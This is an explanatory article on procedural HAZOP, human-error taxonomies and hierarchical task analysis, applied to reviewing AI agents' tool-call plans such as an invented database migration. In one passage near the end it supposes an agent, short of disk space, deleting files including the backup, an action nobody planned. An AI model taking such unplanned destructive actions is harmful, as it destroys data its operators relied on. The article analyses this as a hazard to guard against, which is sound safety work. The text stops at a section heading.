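# Procedural HAZOP and human-error taxonomies for reviewing sequences of actions

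## What it means to review a sequence of actions

Procedural HAZOP is a method for finding the dangers in a procedure, or written sequence of actions, before anyone carries it out. HAZOP stands for "hazard and operability study", a technique that chemical engineers developed in the 1960s to examine the designs of new plants. In the procedural form, a team considers what would happen at each step if somebody skipped it, did it wrongly or did it at the wrong moment. Psychologists and ergonomists have developed related taxonomies of human error and techniques for predicting which errors are credible at each step. All of this work developed around people following instructions in hazardous places. AI agents now write and carry out their own sequences of actions, which raises the question of how much of it applies to them.

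### What a HAZOP team does

A HAZOP starts from intentions. The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) give the order of work as intention, deviation, causes, consequences, safeguards and corrective action. A team of about five to eight people, including designers and plant operators, takes one part of the system, and someone who knows that part explains what it should do. The leader then goes through a set of guide words, short prompts such as "more", "less" or "reverse". Applying a guide word to the intention produces a deviation, a specific way the part could depart from that intention.

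For each deviation, the team works out the possible causes and consequences. If the deviation is credible and its consequences matter, the team looks at the existing safeguards that prevent it, detect it or limit its harm. If these are inadequate, the team records a recommendation and names someone to deal with it. The Department tells teams to keep the meeting moving, because its purpose is to find problems, which can be solved later.

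*Safety Newsletter No.96*, which the chemical company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) circulated to its plants in February 1977, gives a practical reason for using guide words instead of a checklist. People using a checklist do not spot hazards that are missing from it, so they keep adding items until the list is too long for anyone to want to use. Guide words are few and general, and they contain no knowledge of the plant. The team has to supply that knowledge, so the result depends heavily on who is in the room and whether the drawings are accurate.

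### Equipment and procedures

When a team studies equipment, it examines parts such as pipes and vessels and applies guide words to physical quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For example, the team combines "more" with "flow" and looks for whatever could push the flow too high. In a  study of a procedure, the parts are steps and the guide words apply to actions. Rausand (2005), in *HAZOP*, describes this as a small change in which the team breaks the procedure into suitable steps, defines the intention and boundary conditions of each, and then proceeds as in a conventional study.

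Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that in the 1980s teams tended to study batch processes, which run as a series of separate operations, the same way as continuous plants. Each step in a batch needed its own analysis as a discrete action, with different guide words. Without this, teams could miss many of the possible outcomes.

Bridges and Clark (2011), in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*, describe an operator who has to open a feed valve and a steam valve to start up a reactor. Opening the steam valve first may be safe for the operator, with no added risk of burns, falls or cuts. But steam without feed could overheat the reactor and set off a decomposition that generates its own heat, so the feed valve may have to come first. The table shows how the two kinds of study might each find this hazard. Apart from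 the hazard itself, most of the entries are illustrative.

| | Study of the equipment | Study of the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Feed line to the reactor | Step 2: open the steam valve |
| Intention | Feed flows at the design rate | Heat the reactor once feed is flowing |
| Guide word | No (applied to flow) | Out of sequence |
| Deviation | No feed flow while the steam is on | Operator opens the steam valve before the feed valve |
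| Possible cause | Pump stops, or the line blocks | Poor valve labels, or an operator doing two tasks at once |
| Consequence | Reactor overheats and decomposition begins | Reactor overheats and decomposition begins |
| Safeguard | High-temperature alarm | High-temperature alarm, if it is working during startup |
| Recommendation | Shut off steam automatically when feed stops | Lock the steam valve shut until feed flows, and relabel both valves |

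The consequence is the same in both columns, and a good team studying the feed line might well identify it. But that team would be thinking about pumps and blockages. In the right-hand column, no equipment has failed, and both valves end up open, as the procedure requires. The only error is the order in which they were opened, which a drawing of the pipework does not show.

### Origins at ICI

HAZOP originated at ICI, then one of Britain's largest companies, which by the early 1960s was scaling up its plants quickly and having trouble running them. Crawley mentions one plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and another, a little later in the decade, that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. Ken Gee, a production manager, responded by applying "critical examination", a technique ICI used for examining management decisions, to the design of a new phenol plant. Trevor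 Kletz, ICI's long-serving safety adviser, considered this the first recognisable HAZOP, according to Flavell-While's profile of him, *Trevor Kletz*. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) reports that a team of three met three days a week for four months. The team began by looking for alternatives to the design, as critical examination normally does, but later switched to looking for deviations from it, which became the defining feature of HAZOP.

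Rausand dates the work to 1963, while Crawley dates it to 1964. Crawley also gives most of the credit to two other ICI men, Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell, who led a trial of the fully developed method on a boiler plant in 1968.

Sources disagree about what the first HAZOP studies examined. Bridges and Clark, practitioners of procedural HAZOP, call it the oldest form. By their account, it grew at ICI in the 1960s from a simpler method with only two questions: what happens if someone skips the step, and what happens if someone performs it wrong? They cite no source for this, and the other histories suggest otherwise. Crawley writes that the original purpose was to examine the steady running of a large continuous plant. Rausand treats complex operations as a later extension of a technique for chemical process systems. A 1977 ICI newsletter describes a HAZOP as going through the lines on a diagram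 one at a time.

The claim still has some support. Critical examination is part of method study, which analyses how people do a job in order to improve it. Lihou (1990), in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, notes that the early ICI version relied on the questions What? How? When? and Where?, which suit a task at least as well as a pipe. When Crawley and a colleague used HAZOP to analyse a written procedure for the 2015 edition of their guide, Crawley saw this as in some respects a return to those roots. HAZOP's ancestor was therefore about activities, but the first study recognised as a HAZOP was about the design of a plant. These other accounts do not mention any earlier two-question method for procedures at ICI.

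Lihou cites three early publications: Elliott and Owen's 1968 paper on critical examination in process design, Lawley's 1974 paper on operability studies, and the Chemical Industries Association's 1977 guide. Hierarchical task analysis, the best-known way of breaking a task into goals and sub-goals, dates from John Annett and Keith Duncan's work in 1967. Error taxonomies are slightly older. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021), in *State of science*, name Payne and Altman's 1962 taxonomy as one of the first to treat people as processors of information.

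### Words for error

Two sets of terms recur throughout this field, and they answer different questions.

The first describes what an observer would see. An error of omission is a failure to do all or part of a required step. An error of commission is doing something wrongly or doing something that should not have been done at all. Bridges and Clark present the guide words for procedures as subdivisions of these two types. Both errors can occur together, as when an operator throws the wrong switch and leaves the right one untouched.

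The second set describes what went on in the person's head. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason sorts errors by intention. If someone meant to act but the actions did not go as intended, the error is a slip (a failure in carrying out the action) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If the actions went as intended but did not achieve their purpose, the error is probably a mistake, because the intended course of action was inadequate. Some mistakes come from applying the wrong rule to a familiar kind of problem, others from not knowing enough about a new one.

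Reason's medical examples show that the two sets cut across each other. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and an observer would see an error of commission. A junior doctor who does not reduce a dose for a patient with kidney disease, not knowing that the disease calls for it, has made a mistake, and an observer would see an omission. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, yet the patient does get the drug. Seeing that somebody missed a step therefore tells a reviewer little about why, and the remedy usually depends on why. (Researchers have a pair of terms for this gap between an error's form and its cause, "phenotype" and "genotype".)

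Reason also says that omissions are the most common type of error, and argues that this is to be expected. To perform an action at the right time, a person has to form the intention, hold it in memory, carry it out and check on progress. A failure at any of these stages can leave the action undone.

The phrase "human error" needs some care because it can hide problems with equipment or training. Read and colleagues describe how Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist, studied in 1942 why pilots of the B-17 bomber so often crashed on landing. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and sat next to each other, and busy pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to move the flaps. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other, and errors of this kind virtually disappeared. Read and colleagues conclude that the field should shift its focus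 from individual error to the failure of whole systems. One can use the taxonomies without going that far, but Bridges and Clark similarly tell HAZOP teams that "operator error" is never a sufficient entry in the causes column, and that they have to keep looking until they find something like a confusing display or a gap in training.

### Two questions to ask of a procedure

Someone reviewing a procedure can ask what happens if people do not follow the steps, and what happens if the steps themselves are wrong.

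Bridges and Clark focus on what will happen when a step goes wrong, which an organisation has to know because errors are so likely. They treat checking a procedure's accuracy as a separate job, and say a hazard evaluation should assume that someone will eventually depart from even the best procedure. They put the chance of a worker making an error while following a procedure at more than 1 in 100, rising to as much as 1 in 10 per task when people are tired, out of practice or rushing to restart a plant.

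The second question concerns what later sections call a flawed plan, a sequence that does harm even when people follow it exactly, as opposed to faulty execution of a sound plan. The two questions are easy to separate on paper but get mixed together in a meeting. Bridges and Clark print part of a study of a refinery's procedure for losing cooling water, in which the team considered an operator closing the feed valves before shutting down the pump that supplied them, which could damage the pump and start a fire. The main reason an operator might do this was that the procedure listed the steps in that order, so a team looking for departures from the procedure had found a fault in the procedure itself. Crawley reports that the 2015 analysis went further and concluded that the original procedure was dangerous.

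Some errors don't fit the distinction between a wrong instruction and a correct one wrongly carried out. ICI's newsletter describes a batch that went wrong because an operator added 104 kilograms of an ingredient instead of 104 grams. The instruction sheet listed quantities in a column headed "Tonnes", but only this ingredient's entry was in kilograms, written as "0.104 kg". The instruction was correct and the operator did not follow it, but it would be odd to blame only the execution.

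### Agent plans

An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions in software or in the world. It acts through tool calls. Each call names a tool, such as a program that deletes files or sends payments, and supplies arguments, which are the values the tool should use, such as which file to delete or how much money to send and to whom. An agent plan, called a "plan" from here on, is a sequence of steps for an agent to carry out with such tools.

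An agent's plan for clearing old customer records out of a database looks very much like an operating procedure. The agent will copy every record more than seven years old to an archive, check that the archive is complete, and then delete those records from the live system. The order of the steps matters for the same reason as with the two valves. A reviewer can ask what happens if the agent skips the check, deletes before it copies, or uses a cut-off of seven months. Bridges and Clark remark that a team can use their techniques to analyse any procedure, including a computer program.

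The most obvious difference is that an agent's sequence may not exist yet. An agent often chooses its steps as it works, making one call, reading the result and revising what it meant to do next. A half-formed plan would not meet the conditions Bridges and Clark set for review. They want a procedure to be complete, up to date and in use before a team reviews it, and where procedures are less than 80% accurate, they advise writing better ones before finishing the study.

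A procedural HAZOP also takes time. One study, of a rebuilt polyethylene plant in Texas, covered about 700 steps in two and a half weeks of 40-hour meetings, or roughly seven steps an hour. That pace is reasonable for a procedure that operators will use for years, but less so for a plan that an agent can write in seconds and may use once.

It also matters who follows the steps. Bridges and Clark estimate that a procedure needs to be at least 95% accurate, and that people usually compensate for the remaining errors, presumably because an experienced operator notices when an instruction makes no sense. An agent may notice too, or it may pass a wrong argument to a tool that accepts it without raising an error. The same agent often writes the plan and executes it, so a misunderstanding in the plan may persist during execution. Reason's categories are based on human attention and memory. An agent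 can leave out a step, but it is not clear that calling this a lapse would help anyone prevent it.

Whether the methods transfer to agents depends on which guide words still identify credible deviations when the step is a tool call, and on whether agents fail in ways that no existing guide word would prompt a reviewer to consider.

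## Breaking a task or plan into steps: hierarchical task analysis

Before a team can apply guide words to a procedure, somebody has to decide what counts as a step. Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's customer database to a new server, and proposes this plan (an invented one):

1. Back up the old database.
2. Test that the backup restores.
3. Stop writes.
4. Copy the last changes.
5. Compare row counts.
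6. Point the application at the new database.
7. Resume writes.
8. Delete the old database.

Stopping writes means preventing anyone from saving new or changed records while the agent moves the data. Row counts are the numbers of records in each table. A list like this doesn't show how much the steps differ in size and importance. Stopping writes might take one command or changes to a dozen programs, and a mistake in step 8 could do far more damage than a dropped connection in step 4. The list also leaves out the reasons for the steps and what to do if one fails.

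Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) is a common way to fill these gaps. It was first used to train operators in the steel and petrochemical industries. Stanton's *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006) lists later uses, including interface design, workload assessment and error prediction. SHERPA, an error-prediction technique, starts from the lowest-level steps of an HTA, as Stanton and Baber describe in *Error by design*.

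### Building the tree

An HTA starts from the goals of a task. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, explains that people can reach the same goal by different routes, so a list of actions without their purposes can mislead. A goal should be a state that someone could check, such as "the application saves every new record in the new database". For each goal, the analyst asks what evidence would show that people have reached it and what would happen if they did not.

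The analyst then divides the goal into sub-goals. Each has an input (the circumstances that trigger it), an action, and feedback that shows whether the action worked. The sub-goals should not overlap, and together should cover everything the goal requires. Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty's *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* (2013) presents the work as a loop in which the analyst states the sub-goals and their order, checks that they adequately describe the goal above, and decides whether to divide each one again.

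Each level of an HTA needs a "plan", which is a rule for when and in what order people pursue the sub-goals. Annett distinguishes three main types: a fixed sequence, a choice that depends on circumstances, and two or more activities at once. People tend to forget steps in long sequences that they seldom practise, apply the wrong rule when they have a choice, and become distracted or overloaded when they have to do two things at once.

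Annett reproduces the ergonomist Andrew Shepherd's HTA of a supermarket checkout. The top level has five sub-goals: set up the till, deal with customers' purchases, complete the till operations at the end of the shift, clean the conveyor and refer problems to a supervisor. Only the first three form a sequence. The cashier cleans the conveyor when there is a spillage and calls the supervisor when there is a problem they can't handle. Dealing with purchases divides into six parts, including pricing the items. Three levels down, entering a price divides into five operations, and the cashier chooses among them based on whether the goods are loose, the barcode is missing or the barcode fails to scan.

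Aviation researchers use the same method for tasks where mistakes have much worse consequences. *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies* (Huddlestone and Stanton, 2016) reproduces part of an analysis of a Boeing 737's descent, which Marshall and colleagues made in 2003 while developing an error-prediction method. In an HTA of landing an airliner, the sub-goal "reduce airspeed to 190 knots" divides into checking the current airspeed and dialling in the new one. A reviewer who saw only the sub-goal might consider only a pilot who forgets to slow down. Dividing it makes it easier to notice that the pilot could also misread the current speed or dial in the wrong number.

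### When to stop

An analyst could keep dividing steps indefinitely, down to the movement of a finger. Annett and Duncan's 1967 rule is to stop dividing a step when the probability of failure, *p*, multiplied by the cost of failure, *c*, is acceptably low.

If the copying in step 4 of the database plan fails once in 50 runs, and each failure costs $50 in repeated work, the expected loss is $1 per run, so there is little reason to analyse the step further. If the agent deletes the wrong database in step 8 once in 10,000 runs, at a cost of $20 million, the expected loss is $2,000 per run, so step 8 deserves much more attention even though it fails 200 times less often.

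Both numbers are hard to get, and Annett acknowledges that analysts often have to estimate them. If the true rate of wrong deletions were one in 1,000, the expected loss would be $20,000, and a company would need thousands of runs to tell the two rates apart. The rule is also somewhat circular, because an analyst has to judge how likely a step is to fail before dividing it, but may see some of the ways it could fail only after dividing it.

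The right depth also depends on who will do the work. Annett notes that a training programme for complete novices may need far more detail than a study of how new equipment would affect experienced operators. Presumably the same applies to agents, so an analysis detailed enough for one model might be too coarse for another.

Practitioners have looked for rougher substitutes. *Enhancing the Performance of Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2026), from the British consultancy Human Reliability Associates, suggests using a risk matrix to choose which parts of a complex HTA to break down further. Henderson and Hunter, who work for the same firm, outline a scoring scheme in *Developments in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews (HFCTR)* (2018). A step scores 1 if it is related to a major accident and 0 if not. The team multiplies this by a second score, which is higher when protection depends on a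 person. Responding to a high-level alarm on a storage tank scores 1 if an automatic trip would also prevent an overfill, and 2 if there is no trip. Returning paperwork to a tanker driver scores 0. The team does not have to estimate a probability, but the score gives little indication of how often people fail at the step. Henderson and Hunter were not yet using the scheme formally.

Many analysts do not seem to use a stopping rule. Annett cites a survey by Ainsworth and Marshall in which only half of the studies specified one. Patrick, Gregov and Halliday trained a small group of students in the main features of HTA, including the stopping rule, and asked them to analyse painting a door or making a cup of tea. The students did poorly, especially at constructing the hierarchy. Better training improved the results but did not remove the problems. Because the participants were beginners, the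 results are better evidence of how hard HTA is to learn than of how well experts can use it.

### A formal notation

Ordering rules written in ordinary language can be ambiguous. For example, "Do 4 and 5" leaves unclear whether step 4 must finish before step 5 starts. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) avoids this ambiguity by using the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), a notation with a precise mathematical definition. Because of that definition, researchers can use software to check properties of a task and the system around it.

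As in an HTA, activities divide into smaller activities and finally into actions. An activity can have three conditions, each of which is true or false at any moment. Its precondition must be true for it to start, its repeat condition for it to run again, and its completion condition for it to finish. Each division also has one of nine operators, which specify how many of the parts must happen and how they may be arranged in time. Six of the operators allow any order:

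| How many parts must happen | One at a time | May overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or more | optor_seq | optor_par |
| One or more | or_seq | or_par |
| All | and_seq | and_par |

The remaining operators are "ord" (all the parts, in the listed order), "xor" (exactly one part) and "sync" (all the parts at the same moment). Overlapping parts can create additional hazards, which a later section discusses.

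Bolton's example is a coffee machine. To prepare it, the user turns it on, adds water, places a mug and loads a coffee pod, one at a time but in any order. To load the pod, the user lifts the handle, removes any used pod, inserts a fresh one and lowers the handle, in that order. The user can start brewing only after finishing the preparation.

Every activity and action is in one of three states: Ready, Executing or Done. If the parts cannot overlap, a part can start only when its parent (the activity it belongs to) is executing and none of its siblings (the parent's other parts) are:

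StartCondition = (parent.state = Executing) and, for every sibling *s*, (*s*.state ≠ Executing)

Under "ord", the previous sibling must also be Done before a step can start. The start condition therefore depends only on the step's position in the task, whereas the precondition, which the analyst writes, can refer to the world outside the task.

Suppose the database plan is a single fixed sequence of eight steps, and in step 5 the agent finds that the row counts differ. The agent has finished comparing, so step 5 is Done and step 6 meets its start condition. An agent that only follows the order would then point the application at an incomplete database. To prevent this, step 6 needs the precondition that the counts match.

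### The database plan as a tree

In the HTA below, letters mark the sub-goals and the eight steps keep their original numbers. Only step 8 has substeps, because mistakes there have the most serious consequences.

- Goal: the application runs on the new database, with no records lost. *Order: A, then B. If B leaves the application on the new database, do 8 after a week of normal running. Otherwise, stop and report.*
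  - A: a working backup exists. *Order: 1, then 2. If the test fails, repeat from 1 once, then stop and report.*
    - 1 Back up the old database
    - 2 Test that the backup restores
  - B: the application has changed databases without losing a record. *Order: 3, then C. If the counts match, do 6, then 7. If they still differ, do only 7, so that writes resume on the old database.*
    - 3 Stop writes
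    - C: the new database matches the old one. *Order: 4, then 5. If the counts differ, repeat from 4, up to three times.*
      - 4 Copy the last changes
      - 5 Compare row counts
    - 6 Point the application at the new database
    - 7 Resume writes
  - 8 Delete the old database. *Order: 8.1, 8.2, 8.3. If either check fails, stop and report.*
    - 8.1 Check that nothing is still connected to the old database
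    - 8.2 Check that the backup is still readable
    - 8.3 Delete the old database

The table gives each step a precondition and a completion condition.

| Step | True before it starts | True when it is done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Back up | There is enough space on a separate disk | The backup file is complete |
| 2 Test backup | The backup is complete, and there is a spare database to restore it to | The restored copy opens and answers queries |
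| 3 Stop writes | The backup has passed its test, and most of the data is already on the new server | The old database rejects every attempt to write |
| 4 Copy changes | Writes are stopped | The copying tool reports that no changes remain |
| 5 Compare counts | Copying has finished, and writes are still stopped | The agent has both counts for every table |
| 6 Switch application | The counts match, and writes are still stopped | Every running copy of the application uses the new database |
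| 7 Resume writes | Every copy of the application uses the same database | A test record appears in that database |
| 8 Delete old database | The new database has run normally for a week, nothing uses the old one, and the backup is readable | The old database is gone, and the application still works |

Building the tree reveals a gap in the original plan. Sub-goal C requires the new database to match the old one, but copying the last changes achieves this only if the rest of the data has already been copied, and none of the eight steps copies it. The table lists an earlier bulk copy as a precondition of step 3, though a reviewer might reasonably insist on an extra step instead.

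The original list has another problem. Step 3 switches writes off and step 7 switches them back on, so an agent that found mismatched counts and stopped at step 5 would leave writes off, and customers could not place orders. Anyone writing the ordering rule for B would probably notice this, because they have to decide what happens when the counts don't match.

The tree also makes it easier to question step 5. Annett warns that describing tasks as actions ("do x") instead of states to achieve leads people to neglect feedback. "Compare row counts" seems complete as an action, but it is weak evidence that two databases match, because they could have the same number of records with different contents.

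Henderson and Hunter report similar benefits in industry. Staff often review a procedure alone, make one or two minor changes and approve it. Henderson and Hunter have often analysed tasks soon after such a review and found fundamental problems. Organising a long list of actions into sub-goals leads teams to ask what each section is for, and a few teams have abandoned a task as a result. These reports come from consultants' experience with their own method and include no counts. Some of the benefit may also come from having several people discuss the task, whatever form the analysis takes.

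An HTA without ordering rules would probably have missed the problem with steps 3 and 7, and analysts often leave the rules out. According to Huddlestone and Stanton, Ainsworth and Marshall's survey covered about 90 task analyses in defence and the nuclear industry. Only a minority of the military reports that included HTAs gave ordering rules, while most of the nuclear ones did. The tasks in the nuclear reports without rules appeared to be simple sequences. Huddlestone and Stanton suspect that the notation is part of the reason for the omissions, since readers have to remember a rule while finding the sub-goals it refers to elsewhere on the diagram.

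### Agents that choose steps as they go

A tree is harder to build for an agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. The upper levels may still be fairly stable, because an agent can change its steps without changing its goals. A reviewer could approve A, B and C with their conditions, and let the agent choose the commands for copying the last changes. Under the stopping rule, the reviewer should leave open only the parts where mistakes would do little harm, and should settle the details of step 8 in advance.

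If the agent revises part of the plan, the reviewer can use the preconditions to find other steps that need rechecking. Suppose the copying takes longer than expected, and the agent resumes writes early so that customers can order again. This changes step 7, but also affects steps 5 and 6, which both require that writes are still stopped.

For human tasks, analysts can check the tree against how people actually do the work. Human Reliability Associates recommend having an operator walk the team through the job, because people often do not work as the procedure describes. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a log of its earlier runs, but the agent may take different steps next time.

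The tree is least useful when the agent adopts a goal that nobody wrote down. If the backup from step 1 is on the new server, and that server runs out of disk space during step 4, the agent might delete several large files to free space, including the backup. Nobody foresaw this deletion or made it a step in the plan, so no ordering rule or precondition prevents it. The check in 8.2 should stop the agent from deleting the old database as well, but that check comes a week later. One remedy would be to attach the condition to the deletion tool itself, so that it applies whether or not the deletion appears in the tree.

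## How a procedural HAZOP is carried out

Once someone has split a procedure into steps, a team can ask how each step might go wrong. The fullest account of the method cited here comes from Process Improvement Institute (PII), the American consultancy behind Bridges and Clark's paper. PII sells these studies, and it is the source of most of the figures below on how long they take and how much they find.

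### Before the meeting

A plant usually has more procedures than a team can examine closely. Bridges and Clark tell the leader to go through them with an operator beforehand and pick out the parts where mistakes could do the most harm. *Best Practices for Addressing Human Factors during PHAs/HAZOPs* (Bridges and Al-Zahrani, 2019) describes an ethylene plant in Saudi Arabia where the whole team did this on the first day, looking for procedures that could lead to a major process accident and not just an ordinary workplace injury. The leader may also walk through the job on site with operators and read related procedures, such as those for isolating equipment before maintenance.

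The team then has to agree on the state of the plant when step 1 begins. Palmer and Chung, in *An Automated System for Batch Hazard and Operability Studies*, use a short procedure for filling a reactor from a tank:

1. Open the valve between the tank and the pump.
2. Start the pump.
3. Open the valve between the pump and the reactor.
4. Wait until the reactor is 30% full.
5. Close the valve between the pump and the reactor.
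6. Stop the pump.
7. Close the valve between the tank and the pump.

Palmer and Chung wrote CHECKOP, software that removes or moves steps in a procedure like this and simulates the result. When it removes step 1, it reports that the reactor never fills, but only because it assumes an idle plant with every valve closed. If the previous shift had left the first valve open, skipping step 1 would make no difference. If it had left cleaning water in the reactor, following every step correctly might still be dangerous.

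Next, the team splits each written step into single actions. Bridges and Clark suggest asking whether a step is really three or five actions. "Fill the reactor to 30%" could cover the whole list above. A team that applied "skip" to it would think of an empty reactor, but probably not of a pump running with its inlet shut.

### Who takes part

The team is much like the one for an equipment study. Rausand says that the leader should have no responsibility for the process or for carrying out the work, and that a secretary should keep the worksheet. The New South Wales Department of Planning wants at least one member to have the authority to approve changes, including expensive ones.

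Operators matter even more in a procedural HAZOP than in an equipment study. Bridges and Clark say that a thorough review usually needs two, one senior and one junior. They don't explain why, but one of their cases suggests a reason. A company was reviewing its procedure for switching between a reactor's two catalyst feeders. The procedure didn't tell operators to close a drain valve or, later, to verify that it was closed. If an operator left the drain open and then opened the feed line, fluid would rush backwards out of the reactor and could over-pressurise a drum.

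The senior operators on the team knew what that backflow sounded like. During the review, they realised that a newcomer might not know the noise was abnormal and might react too slowly. The team revised its view of how likely the accident was and recommended a corrected procedure with a checklist. The company also fitted a larger relief valve on the drum.

In this case the senior operators worked it out for themselves. But experienced people can misjudge what a beginner doesn't know, and a junior operator can say that nobody ever mentioned the valve. The senior operator is presumably there to describe how the crew really does the job and what has gone wrong before.

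Bridges and Al-Zahrani think that whether a study finds hazards from human error depends most on how well its leader understands human factors (the ways equipment, training and working conditions make errors more or less likely). This is plausible, but they offer no data for it, and PII also trains leaders.

### The guide words

The table lists all of PII's guide words, with paraphrased definitions. The examples are illustrative, and most refer to the reactor procedure above.

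| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The written procedure lacks a step or precaution that should come before this one | No step tells the operator to close the reactor's drain valve |
| Skip | Nobody does what the step intends | The operator does not open the valve from the tank |
| Part of | Somebody does only some of the step, usually one with several nearly simultaneous actions | Told to open valves A, B and C, the operator opens only A and B |
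| More | Somebody does too much, or does it too fast | The operator lets the reactor fill to 60% |
| Less | Somebody does too little, or does it too slowly | The operator stops at 10% |
| Out of sequence | Somebody does the step too early | The operator starts the pump before opening the valve from the tank |
| As well as | The operator does the step correctly, but something else happens too | The operator also opens a valve from a second tank |
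| Other than, or reverse | Somebody uses the wrong device or material, or operates the right device in the wrong way | The operator starts the pump on the wrong tank |

Practitioners added the guide word "missing" in the early 1990s. It covers faults in the procedure itself, while the other seven guide words cover departures from it. Some guide words don't fit every step. For example, "more" makes little sense for a valve that is either open or shut. "Other than" always also involves a "skip", so if an operator might start the wrong pump, the team has to work out the effects of both running that pump and not running the right one.

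PII also uses a shorter version with only two phrases. "Step not performed" covers "missing", "skip" and "part of", and "step performed wrong" covers everything else. The shortest version, a what-if analysis, has no guide words and does not go step by step. The team reads the whole procedure, asks which mistakes could lead to the consequences it is worried about, and then looks for the causes and safeguards as usual.

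Bridges and Clark recommend the full set where a deviation could have extremely large consequences. They recommend the two phrases for complex systems, costly mistakes or steps that could go wrong with several different consequences. What-if is enough for tasks that are simple, well understood or not very hazardous. In their experience, most procedures are in this last group, and newly trained leaders tend to analyse procedures in more detail than necessary.

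PII does not seem to follow this rule closely. At the Saudi plant, the team used the two phrases for the most hazardous procedures and what-if for the rest, even though one hazard it found was an explosion that could have killed several people. Bridges and Al-Zahrani say the two-phrase version is normally the best choice, but Bridges and Clark accept that it has weaknesses, which an experienced leader has to make up for. Neither paper reports a trial of both versions on the same procedure, so it is hard to judge how much the shorter one misses.

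### Causes, safeguards and steps that only check

For each deviation, the team looks for whatever might lead somebody to make the mistake, such as training that doesn't stress the step, rather than stopping at "operator error". Bridges and Al-Zahrani also want teams to consider two failures happening together. HAZOP teams traditionally don't, but Bridges and Al-Zahrani say that no official rule ever forbade it and that such combinations are fairly common when people carry out procedures.

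The team then records the consequences and the existing safeguards. Rausand sorts safeguards into five types: those that detect a deviation, compensate for it, prevent it, stop it from escalating, or relieve the process of its effects, as a pressure relief valve does. The New South Wales Department of Planning advises recording safeguards even when the team recommends no change, so that nobody later removes one without knowing what it was for.

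Bridges and Clark tell teams not to analyse steps that begin with words such as "check", "verify", "ensure" or "inspect", or any other step whose omission would only remove one layer of protection. These steps will appear in the worksheet anyway, as safeguards against deviations from other steps. In the catalyst case, verifying that the drain valve is closed is a safeguard against leaving it open. If the team also asked what would happen if someone skipped the verification, it would arrive at the same over-pressurised drum. Teams studying equipment likewise list relief valves as safeguards without examining them separately.

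The rule saves time, but it only works if the team studies some other deviation that the check protects against. Suppose a procedure begins with "Check that the reactor is empty". The hazard is material left over from the last batch, which no later step in the procedure introduces. A team that left the check out of its review could miss this hazard unless it had already questioned the assumed starting state. "Ensure" can also be ambiguous. "Ensure that the bypass valve is closed" is a check if somebody has already closed the valve, but an action if it is still open.

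After the step-by-step review, PII has the team go through a checklist of general problems, such as poor lighting, too many alarms or long shifts. This usually produces only 1% to 5% of the recommendations, but it takes very little effort.

### A worked example: losing cooling water

Bridges and Clark's refinery procedure, which listed two steps in the wrong order, covers the loss of cooling water in an alkylation unit. The unit makes a component of petrol by reacting olefins (a family of reactive hydrocarbons) in the presence of hydrofluoric acid. The reaction gives off heat, so operators have to act quickly if the cooling water fails. In step 2, operators "block in" the olefin feed to both reactors at the flow control valves, which means isolating it so that nothing can flow. In step 3, they shut down the olefin supply pump.

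The table gives the team's two-phrase analysis of step 2, slightly shortened.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step not performed | Operator fails to block in one reactor, perhaps because the control room and field operators misunderstand each other; or a control valve sticks open or leaks | Olefin keeps flowing without cooling, so the reaction may run away or the reactor overfill, raising the pressure | Alarms for high temperature, pressure and level; flow and level indicators; field operator may hear the flow | None |
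| Step not performed | Operator does not check that the bypass valve is closed, because the procedure doesn't mention it; or the bypass leaks | As above | As above, though the flow indicator is probably not sensitive enough for small flows; training to check bypasses | None |
| Step not performed | Operator does not command the control valve to close, because the procedure says "block in" and not "close" | Valve may open fully at restart, giving poor product or possibly a runaway reaction | Training to command valves closed before the field operator blocks them in | 37: adopt good rules for writing procedures, including common terms |
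| Step performed wrong | Operator closes the feed valves before stopping the pump, mainly because the steps are in the wrong order | Pump pushes against closed valves; its seal may fail and leak, causing a small fire | Step 3, which says to stop the pump; in practice, operators usually do step 3 before step 2 | 41: move step 3 ahead of step 2 |
| Step performed wrong | Field operator closes the block valves on both sides of the control valve | Liquid between the valves may expand as it warms and damage a valve | Training to close only one block valve | None |

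Three of the five causes involve the procedure's text: it leaves out a precaution, uses an unclear term and puts two steps in the wrong order. The wrong order had probably done little harm so far, because operators usually stopped the pump first regardless of the written order. But a new operator who followed the instructions exactly could have damaged the pump, so recommendation 41 changes the procedure to match what operators already did.

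The team was less strict about the bypass valve. Although it knew that the procedure didn't mention the valve and that the flow indicator would probably miss a small leak, it relied on training and alarms and made no recommendation. Another team might well have added a line to the procedure. The safeguards in the first row are nearly all ways of detecting the problem, so they are weaker than they look. Unless one also shuts something off automatically, somebody still has to notice the warning and close the valve.

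The full set of guide words would probably have led to much the same list. "Part of" suggests blocking in one reactor and forgetting the other, "out of sequence" suggests closing the valves before stopping the pump, and "as well as" suggests closing a second block valve. But "less" would also have prompted the team to consider an operator who closes the valves too slowly. PII's definition of "step performed wrong" doesn't cover speed, and the worksheet has no entry for a slow response, although the reactors have already lost their cooling. An experienced leader might have raised this anyway, or the team might have decided there was plenty of time.

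### Guide words in IEC 61882 and in batch studies

The international standard for HAZOP is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It applies to many kinds of system, and its annex of examples includes one on procedures.

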